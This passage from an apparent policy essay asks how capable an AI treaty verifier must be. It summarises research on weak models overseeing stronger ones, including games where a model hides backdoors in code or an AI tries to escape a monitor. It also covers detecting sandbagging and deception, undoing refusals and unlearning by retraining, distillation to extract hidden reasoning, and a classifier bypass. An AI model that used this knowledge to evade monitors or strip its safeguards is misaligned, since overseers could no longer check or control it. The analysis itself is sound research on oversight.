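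Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, from network addresses, account data and similar evidence. But it competes with them, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Moonshot declined to comment, and China's commerce ministry had already dismissed American distillation claims as baseless, as 林 reported in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026). China's internet regulator still began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the user data they had allegedly sent to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

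There is also disagreement about how much distillation helps. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks many people in Washington exaggerate its importance. He attributes DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Both could be right, because distillation could help a company substantially without being the main reason for its success.

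The companies put most effort into getting Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working before an answer. Anthropic normally hides the full reasoning from users, so the companies kept looking for ways to make Claude reveal it. A thief who had a verifier's weights could read all of the model's reasoning and generate as many examples as the available chips allowed, and no one could stop the thief by banning an account. A lagging state could use those examples to improve its own models permanently, so it might still benefit from the theft after the six months in the earlier example had passed.

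### Learning how the makers built it

A thief may also want the methods behind the verifier. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines *algorithmic insights* as new techniques, methods and design know-how that substantially improve AI systems. An insight might be a more efficient design, a better way to clean training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run.

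A thief who steals a model's weights can run that model immediately, but gains only that model. An insight into how to build models is useless until the thief builds one with it, but it can then improve every model they build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots much more helpful. Someone who had stolen the method before publication would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

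About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A stolen insight that halved a thief's computing needs would therefore be worth about eight months of the field's progress. Its value would last until others found the same method or a better one, which might take weeks or years.

A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use an insight into how the verifier was made. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without them could still sell the insight to a better-equipped buyer. This reverses the ranking of the three thieves by how much they gain. The party with its own frontier models gains nothing from running the verifier but may gain the most from learning how its rival made it. The criminal group can use the verifier to hack better for some months but can only sell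 a training method.

Weights reveal only some of the insights behind a model. A thief who also had the code that runs them could see the model's basic design, but a clever way of choosing training data may leave no recognisable trace. A verifier built from an old or public model would reveal little that a rival didn't already know, while one built from a company's newest private model could expose a design new to everyone outside the company.

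People can leak insights without accessing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought attackers at every skill level could feasibly exploit human sources and careless staff. A shared verifier would bring engineers from both governments together to discuss how it works, so the host would have to decide beforehand what its own engineers may explain.

### What a yes-or-no verifier leaves open

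A yes-or-no verifier that issued 1,000 verdicts a day would take more than 400 years to give as many answers as Alibaba allegedly collected in three months, and its verdicts would include no reasoning.

The inspected party would also learn very little from most of the verdicts. A verdict carries a full bit of information only if yes and no are equally likely. If 99% of the answers are yes, each carries about 0.08 bits on average, and 1,000 of them carry about 80. An inspected party that saved all its verdicts might learn roughly where the boundary between yes and no lies, but it couldn't rebuild the verifier from them.

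Using the verdicts as rewards is more feasible, because reinforcement learning can work with just a yes or no, but it needs many verdicts. The DeepSeek model made 4,096 checks on a single hard problem before it revised anything, which would use up four days of verdicts. The inspected party would also have to submit its training attempts as if they were real records, with the same risk of exposure as rehearsing in real inspections.

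Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its outputs and response times. The operators could prevent leaks through timing by releasing all verdicts at fixed times.

Limiting the verifier's answers does nothing to prevent theft of the weights or leaks by people. It also doesn't affect what the two governments learn before inspections begin. If each insists on examining the weights, each will see the design with the other's permission. A government that wants to keep its best designs secret would have to offer a model whose design it doesn't mind revealing.

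## How capable a verifier must be to do its job

A government is unlikely to be willing to reveal its best design, so a shared verifier may have to be an older or simpler model. Whether such a model would be good enough depends on what it has to check under the treaty. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors must establish which models, data and code a party really used before they can run tests on them. Checking most rules starts with this step, but the tests that follow can require anything from simple arithmetic to judging a question on which experts disagree.

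### Five kinds of treaty question

The table runs from the questions that take least ability to check to those that take most.

| Kind of question | Example | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting computation | Did this training run stay below 10²⁵ operations? | Arithmetic on records that nobody has falsified |
| Matching a rerun to a record | Did this model really produce this output? | Computing power and a comparison |
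| Checking a certificate | Does this proof show that the logging program never skips a job? | A small fixed program |
| Judging what research is for | Is this project meant to develop a banned training method? | A researcher's judgement |
| Judging a model's intentions | Did this model hide an ability during a test? | Knowledge of why a model acts as it does, which nobody can yet reliably get |

Baker and colleagues imagine a rule requiring developers to test future frontier models for how much they would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them widely. Inspectors could confirm that the tested model is the deployed one, and could rerun the test to confirm the score. Neither step takes much intelligence. But under the same rule, someone must also judge whether the test measures the danger and whether the model deliberately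 underperformed.

No verifier can find data centres that a state has hidden, so Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

### Counting and matching

To check a limit on training computation, a program has to work out

C = N × r × u × t

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, r is the most operations a chip can do in a second, u is the share of that maximum the chips actually reach, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second, work at 40% of it for 30 days. They do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, which just breaks a limit of 10²⁵. If the operator claims that they reached only 20%, the total is half as large and the run looks legal.

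A pocket calculator could do this sum, but u is harder to determine, and Baker and colleagues list it among the unsolved research problems. Engineers need to estimate how efficiently a given job could run and how much power it would then draw, so that meters in the data centre can reveal a false claim. They would do this work before inspections began and build the results into the program, so the verifier itself wouldn't need to be very capable.

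Matching is similar. If a fraction f of a data centre's records is false, and the verifier reruns n records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one record in 100 is false, rerunning 300 records chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. If one in 1,000 is false, the same chance requires about 3,000 reruns. These numbers are the same whether the data centre keeps a million records or a billion. A more intelligent verifier could rerun suspicious records first, but a cheat might be able to predict its choices, which is impossible when records are chosen at random.

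Two problems complicate matching a rerun to the original. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, or when a chip adds numbers in a different order, so the two sides need either a way to make reruns exact or an agreed margin of error. Baker and colleagues also want tests that detect code and data designed to make a partial rerun look right. Writing those tests will require skilled people, and running them may require more judgement than a simple comparison.

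A match between a company's record and a rerun of the work proves only that the record is true. A company could accurately record forbidden work, and a verifier that only compared records with reruns would find nothing wrong.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 takes some time, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get larger. Researchers who factored a 250-digit number in 2020 used about 2,700 years of processor time, and a laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second.

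The pair of factors is a certificate in its simplest form. A formal proof extends the idea to almost any claim expressible in mathematical language. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. It can do this without understanding why a step is useful or being able to devise the proof itself, and it works equally well whether the author is a student or a model far more capable than anything the inspectors have. An author can't get a bad step accepted by explaining it persuasively, since the kernel checks only the formal steps.

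The same method works on software, which is closer to what a treaty needs. Writing such proofs by hand is slow; the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A capable model could shorten that work, and the inspectors would still need only the proof checker's kernel to check the result.

Proofs would be especially useful for the software at an inspection site. A network tap, a logging program and the filter that lets only a yes or no out of the machine are all small programs with fairly simple functions. The host could have its best private model prove that the filter never releases more than one bit. The other government would check the proof with its own copy of the kernel, and the model would never leave the host's premises.

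This arrangement removes the reason to steal the verifier, since proof-checking programs are free to download. It also makes rehearsal harmless, because a party that practises against a proof checker will either fail or produce a valid proof, which is what the inspectors wanted. The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety research, where tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify are suitable even for AIs that nobody trusts.

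### Writing down the right claim

A proof establishes only its exact claim. For example, a proof might show that a logging program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That guarantee would be valuable, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. A treaty inspector who read only "proved secure" would believe far more than the proof supports.

The claim can also be true without serving the purpose of the rule. Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations. A company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, stops, and starts a new run of the same size from the finished weights. It can supply a valid certificate for each run, though the model has now had 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations of training. Negotiators could close this gap by counting the computation from all the earlier runs a model builds on, but only if they anticipate the problem. Baker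 and colleagues note more generally that even perfect verification of a technical rule doesn't establish whether the rule addresses the danger that worried the governments.

A proof about code also does not show whether a data centre ran that code. Certificates therefore work only alongside attestation or reruns, which check that the machine ran the proved program.

Many of the things a treaty might forbid can't be stated formally. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a novel training algorithm, or of research meant to make AI systems design their successors. frmsaul gives a similar example from safety research, the question of whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. People also have to decide which numbers are worth measuring. A verifier for such rules has to use judgement, and the party whose work it judges may have a more capable model.

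### Weak overseers and strong opponents

Researchers have studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The experiment did not test whether such supervision works when someone is trying to defeat the supervisor, as a cheating state would.

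In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or prevent something and an opposing "Houdini" tries to get away with it.

- In *Mafia*, five villagers talk and vote to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the Guards.
- In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who is the Guard, picks one.
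- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a short program, which must still pass its normal tests. The Guard reads the program and decides whether it is suspicious.
- In *Wargames*, a fictional company's AI tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

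p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with scores from Chatbot Arena, a measure of general ability based on people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected three stages. Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game at all and its rating stays flat. Above the minimum, its rating rises steadily with general ability. Eventually it plays perfectly, as is possible in noughts and crosses, and further gains in general ability make no difference. The slope in the middle stage matters most for a treaty. It shows how much better a verifier becomes at inspection with each gain in general ability, and each gain also makes the verifier more valuable to a thief.

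| Game | What happens as models become more capable | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, oversight nearly always fails in three of the four games. Its success rate is much higher in the fourth, Debate, but hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

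These percentages are calculated from fitted curves and assume a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether a chain helps depends on how large an advantage Guards have over Houdinis of the same general ability. Suppose that ratings on both sides rise point for point with general ability, and that Guards have a 400-point advantage. A Guard then wins 50% of the time against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher, because their ratings in the game are equal. If an intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. Four steps lower the figure to 52%, because there are more chances to fail. If Guards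 have no advantage, the chain reduces the success rate from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

Two governments could choose a verifier in steps, starting with a model they both trust and having each model vet a stronger one. But a stronger verifier would also be more worth stealing, and a mistake at any step would put an untrustworthy model in charge of inspections.

Backdoor Code is the game most like a treaty inspection, since the Guard has to find a backdoor that a more capable author has hidden in code. Guards hardly improved at it as they became more capable. This weakens the case for a strong verifier, because the extra ability would make it more tempting to steal without making it much better at this job. The results also give some support to using a weak verifier, since even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards barely half the time. Stronger Houdinis were better at producing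 backdoors that worked, but not at hiding them.

However, the programs in that game were short, and people often found the backdoors obvious. A real data centre's code spans many interdependent files. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were following instructions to deceive. A model trained to deceive might do better.

A gap of 400 points is also larger than many verifiers would face. On the Elo scale, a gap that size means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. An open-weight verifier a few months behind the frontier would probably face a smaller gap, although these ratings don't convert directly into months.

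### Judging research

When a rule depends on a project's purpose, the verifier needs something like a researcher's judgement. No published test measures that judgement directly. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether models can tell good research from bad, which is a different task but requires much of the same understanding.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude wrote the proposals in answer to questions that were mostly derived from 93 real proposals. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals in each group from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

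Before the discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. After it, they agreed 68% of the time on the preferences they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

On those 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

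Even so, the results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that general ability doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. A government that shared a more capable model might make it more attractive to steal without getting a better verifier.

The test may be unfair to the models in some ways. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that its set-up gave the models enough resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each one answered it.

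*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a different kind of test. A model must choose between two directions at a fork in a long task that an AI agent has already carried out, and the record of the task shows which direction turned out better. Training a student model to make these choices improved its judgement on tasks it had not seen. Its advice raised another model's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%.

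The difference may be whether there is an outcome to learn from. A fork in a finished task has one, but the value of a safety proposal may stay in doubt for years. Judging a research project's purpose is more like judging the proposal, because a company that wants to hide the real purpose will not record it. Governments could make their own training cases by asking their researchers to disguise projects whose purpose is known, but the model would learn to recognise the disguises those researchers thought of.

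The disagreement among the researchers matters as much for a treaty as the models' scores. They worked in the same field and had no reason to mislead one another, yet at first they agreed little more than half the time. Experts from two rival governments would have stronger reasons to disagree. If people can't agree on whether a project breaks a rule, no verifier can settle the question, because neither side would accept an answer it thought wrong.

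A verifier also makes more errors the more it reads. Suppose an inspected party has 10,000 projects, of which ten are forbidden, and the verifier judges each project correctly 90% of the time. It would flag nine of the forbidden projects and 999 lawful ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Even at 99.9% accuracy, half of its flags would be false. A verifier that judges purpose can therefore help inspectors decide where to look, but it would need to be extraordinarily accurate for a flag alone to justify an accusation.

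Relying on people alone would not work for long. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* warns that if models write millions of lines of very complicated code, people may find it hard to tell whether the models are acting as intended. An inspector reading a rival's code would have the same difficulty and would get less help from the code's owners.

### Judging a model's intentions

A treaty might ban models that would resist being shut down, or require proof that a model did not deliberately do badly on a weapons test. Checking compliance with such rules requires determining what a model would do, and why, in situations that inspectors can't reproduce. Baig and colleagues mention detecting deceptive models as a problem whose answers are hard to verify, because it depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model.

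Progress here requires more than waiting for better tools. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

A more capable verifier might notice inconsistencies that a weak one would miss. But the two governments would have the same doubts about its intentions as about the inspected model's, with no better way to resolve them. A proof checker has no goals, so it doesn't raise this problem. A simple verifier can confirm how a model behaved in a set of agreed tests. The governments could write the rule about that behaviour, as long as they remember that a model may act differently outside the tests.

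### What a weak verifier can settle

A weak verifier can settle questions that involve counting, matching or checking certificates, provided that engineers have secured the evidence and negotiators have written the rule precisely. A more capable verifier would not answer these questions much better. Neither can determine what a model intends at present.

How capable a verifier must be to judge the purpose of research depends on whether it has to confirm a violation or rule one out. Suppose a company's logs describe a project as routine maintenance, but someone suspects it was testing a banned training method. If they can point to the code, the chips and the dates, a weak verifier can rerun the experiment and check whether it used the banned method, as long as the treaty defines that method clearly enough. The verifier doesn't have to trust the source of the suspicion, which could be a whistleblower,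 a human inspector or the company's own AI agents.

Ruling out a violation is much harder than confirming one, because there is no single piece of evidence to check. The verifier has to read everything and recognise forbidden work in whatever form it takes. A weak verifier can't do this against a skilled opponent, and the results from Backdoor Code and TASTE give little reason to think today's strongest models could do it reliably either. A finding of "no violation" of a rule against certain kinds of work should therefore carry much less weight than the same finding on a limit on computing.

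Negotiators can avoid some of the difficulty of judging an experiment's purpose by basing the rules on how much computing it uses. A treaty could require each side to register every experiment that uses more than an agreed number of chip-hours, and a simple program could compare the logs with the register. An unregistered experiment above the threshold would be a violation whatever its purpose. But lawful researchers would have to declare their work too, and a state could still register a forbidden project under a false description.

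The two sides could also have their models argue a doubtful case before a weak judge. One side's model would look for signs of a violation in the records, and the other's would respond. Models from rival states are unlikely to cooperate in deceiving the judge, as two models from the same developer might. But the accusing side's model would have to read the inspected party's records, so it would need to run inside the sealed machine. If it were one of that government's best models, the risk of theft would move from the judge to the accusing model.

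## Whether a narrow verifier stays narrow after theft

If some checks need a capable model, the two governments could still try to make it less useful to a thief by limiting what it will do. A limit survives theft only if it changes what the model can do. Filters, access rules and output limits stay at the site when a thief copies the weights.

Refusals are a less obvious case, because developers train them into the weights. But they are usually shallow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites an argument that safety training often forms a "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. A thief can undo the refusals with a little further training. An ability that the weights lack altogether is harder to add, because the thief has to build it.

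### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how much a developer can do with restrictions around a model. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. By June, about 200 organisations had access.

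On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Mythos 5 to the same defenders, without the cybersecurity filters, and released Fable 5 to everyone with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, it passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

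The Claims Journal headline was therefore right about the service customers could buy but wrong about the weights, because a thief who copied Fable 5 would have had the hacking skills of Mythos 5.

Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

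Anthropic played down the finding. In its tests, weaker models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. But the company could withdraw the model, tighten the filter and restore access only because it controlled the weights, and nobody could take those steps with a stolen copy.

A filter like Fable 5's would also block some of the work a verifier has to do. Anthropic classes requests to find security vulnerabilities as ambiguous, since the person asking may be a defender or an attacker, and its classifiers block them. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A verifier that reads a data centre's monitoring software has to look for hidden flaws constantly, so it could not do its job unless its operators set the filter less strictly than Anthropic did, which would weaken the filter's protection even before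 a theft.

### Ways to remove a capability

Researchers have tried four main ways to make a model that lacks a given ability. Most of their experiments use a harmless stand-in, such as medicine, or test general knowledge related to biological weapons.

A model can't memorise facts from documents left out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats before training. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

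In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases from the training data, so that the model could still learn from the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. Filtering made the model slightly worse at biology and did not affect other subjects.

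In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second step to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they showed the model some of the removed medical documents and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them.

In **unlearning**, the developer trains a finished model to do badly on the unwanted subject. This takes little compute, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score on that subject may reflect suppression rather than lasting removal.

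**Distilling an unlearned model.** Distillation can protect a model as well as copy one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed a skill by unlearning, then trained a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model picked up the abilities on show but not the hidden one. To save computing, they also tried damaging the old model instead of starting from nothing. Its new weights were

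W′ = (1 − α)W + αβN

where W stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. Training the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one then repaired its useful skills. A higher α made the removal harder to undo but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as perfect filtering and took 60–80% of the computing.

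**Confining knowledge to removable parts.** Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved part of a network for biology. Text about biology changed only the reserved part, while the model learned from other text with that part switched off. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. This method handles mislabelled documents better than data filtering does, because biology text that isn't labelled as biology still tends to change mainly the reserved part.

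Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, did something similar to finished *mixture-of-experts* models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues added new experts, steered hazardous knowledge into them, and then deleted them. The developer can keep the full model and release the reduced one.

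| Method | Largest model | How it held up to further training | Cost in other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Still resistant after about 300 million tokens | None found in unrelated skills |
| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Undone by 2.1 million tokens, against 0.1 million for filtering alone | Weaker biology |
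| Unlearning and distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | Harder to undo than unlearning alone | 4.88% lower on a general-knowledge test |
| A reserved part (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Undone by 92 million tokens, against 13 million for unlearning | 6% more computing to reach the same general ability |
| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | 35 billion | Score on hazardous biology rose from 32% to 43% after 250 million tokens; the best rival method went from 44% to 78% | Less than 3 points on a general-knowledge test |

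These results aren't directly comparable. Filtering looks strong in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and very weak in Glarou and Jaggi's, probably in part because the tests differ. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, which a model can get better at by picking up the style of medical papers. Jin and colleagues used ordinary further training, whereas a thief would choose material to restore the missing skill.

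All these models are also small, and the largest has about one-eightieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Glarou and Jaggi's method worked better in larger models, where its resistance rose from three times that of filtering alone to 20 times. But Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. Nobody knows which trend would matter more in a frontier model.

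The methods also differ in what the two governments would have to build. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a strong filtered verifier would need its own frontier-scale training run. A treaty that banned such runs would have to make an exception for this one. Removable experts would not need a new run of that scale because a developer can add them to an existing model.

### What retraining would cost a thief

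A thief who holds the weights can train the model further on whatever it lacks, which is nearly always much cheaper than building a model from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At the same speed, the original training on 550 billion tokens would have taken about 61,000 chip-hours. A thief could therefore retrain for a hundred times as long and still use less than 6% of the chip-hours needed to start again. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the text that undid the removal was about one ten-thousandth of the original training text.

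O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone able to retrain a model briefly could probably continue for longer. They suspect that the main obstacle is finding good training material. The makers of the biology dataset they used reported that it and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. That might deter a criminal group, but a state could easily afford it, and a state with a weapons programme might already have better material.

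The thief may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when given the relevant passage. Adding another safeguard made this harder, but none of the researchers' defences withstood an attack that combined reference material with retraining.

The operators of a verifier could use the same property. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A verifier could likewise start each inspection with a reference library that its guards store elsewhere, so someone who stole only the weights would not get the library. But the tests behind this idea were easy, because the passage given to the model contained the answer. An inspector often has to apply general knowledge to a case that no document describes.

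Removing one subject from a verifier also leaves the thief all its other abilities. A commercial developer wants a method that removes weapons knowledge and leaves coding ability untouched, but a lagging state would mostly want the coding ability. If a verifier were six months ahead of that state's models, removing its knowledge of viruses would do little to shorten the lead.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tries to make a model forget everything outside a chosen field, which is much closer to what a narrow verifier needs. But after further training on only 400 ordinary examples, attempts to get harmful answers from the model succeeded about 40% of the time. A new model trained on the chosen field alone scored nearly zero because it never learned basic language. So for now, a narrow language model has to begin as a general one, and its old abilities may be easy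 to revive.

### Checking that the capability is gone

Neither government could rely on questioning the verifier to learn what it cannot do. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model trained to imitate the English-only one had no such advantage, so the bilingual model's Korean had survived in its weights even though this could not be seen in its answers.

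Knowing that the developer removed the right data also doesn't guarantee that a stolen verifier will stay narrow. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model trained without the relevant data recovers an ability in one training step. A guarantee would also have to cover how the weights change under attack.

Each government would therefore have to try retraining the verifier for itself. Even then, it would learn only how well the verifier withstood the methods it tried. The test also requires the weights, so a government that wanted proof that the verifier would be harmless if stolen would first need permission to work on a copy.

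### Skills that verifying cannot do without

Better methods of removing abilities from a model would not help with an ability the verifier needs. To recognize a training run disguised as ordinary use, it has to know how training divides work between chips, how often the chips exchange results and how much power they draw. An engineer needs much of the same knowledge to run the training. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know how a piece of dangerous code works may mistake it for an ordinary function.

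Recognising something can still take less skill than doing it. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the model they guard. To build their filter, Rathi and Radford trained a model with 65 million parameters that was slightly better at picking out medical words than a general model six times its size. But recognising a subject is easier than judging what someone is doing with it, and nobody had disguised the medical text.

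In another of Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models could tell medical words from other words almost as well as unfiltered ones, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models did the first task mainly by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A verifier never shown text about AI training might likewise detect that a file's subject was unfamiliar but be unable to tell a lawful experiment from a banned one.

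Security work has the same difficulty. *Hephaestus* (2026), a proposal for an AI that does cybersecurity research, calls dual use "intrinsic" to the field because attackers can reuse many of the skills that good research requires. *CyberDualEval* (2026) at least divides the work into three stages: analysing a flaw, writing a proof of concept that shows the flaw is real, and writing an exploit that an attacker could use. In one example, the proof of concept crashes a program under a testing tool and gives an attacker nothing beyond the crash.

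A treaty verifier would need the first stage and sometimes the second, so its makers might try to remove only the third. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and harmful versions of a task share much of their processing in a model's early and middle layers, and separate mainly in the later ones. If so, training away the exploit stage could damage the analysis. Even if the analysis survived, a thief would have most of what is needed to train the exploit stage back in.

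It is also difficult to list in advance everything that should be removed from the training data. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models could, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. Their training data presumably included plenty of biology, so a model trained without that material might have failed. But a developer who removed only texts about that task would probably not have removed the ability.

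### One verifier, task by task

Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs, bans one training method, and requires tests of whether new models could help someone build a weapon. A single verifier inside a data centre might have five tasks.

| Task | What its makers could remove | What has to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Compare reruns with recorded results | Everything, since an ordinary program can do it | Arithmetic |
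| Tell training from answering users in the logs | Weapons knowledge, hacking, most programming | How training uses chips, memory and power |
| Look for hidden flaws in the monitoring software | Weapons knowledge, AI research, perhaps exploit writing | How code fails and how an attacker would take advantage |
| Decide whether research code uses the banned method | Weapons knowledge, hacking | AI research, including the banned method |
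| Grade a model's answers about weapons | Hacking, AI research | Enough weapons knowledge to tell a useful answer from a useless one |

If one model does all five tasks, its makers can remove only the knowledge that none of the tasks requires. They could remove its knowledge of medicine, law and literature, but few thieves would want the model for those. It would have to keep its knowledge of weapons, hacking and AI research.

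Each model could be cut back much further if it handled only one task. The log reader could be small and contain no weapons knowledge, so a thief who stole it would learn little beyond ordinary engineering. Weapons experts could write a marking guide for the grader and keep it in the locked library, so the grader's weights would need to contain less of their knowledge. Grading with a guide is similar to answering the open-book questions that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could handle, although the guide might not cover an unusual answer.

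Formal proofs could replace the search for hidden flaws in small monitoring programs, but larger ones would still need a reader who understands attacks.

Judging research code is the hardest task to make safe. A library could describe the banned method, but the verifier would still have to recognise it in unfamiliar code, where it might have another name and be mixed with lawful work. That requires a broad understanding of AI research, which is the ability a lagging state would most like to steal.

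The verifier's makers could leave out the later training that teaches a model to carry out long projects on its own, since a verifier only has to read and judge. This may not protect much, because Rathi and Radford describe the later stages of training as mostly drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. A state that trains its own models could give a stolen verifier that training, though a criminal group would probably find it much harder.

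## Which custody arrangement suits which level of capability

An inspection brings a verifier together with the inspected party's records, code and model weights. The inspected party doesn't want these to leave its site, and the owner of a secret verifier doesn't want to send it there, because the inspected party controls the building and most of the people in it.

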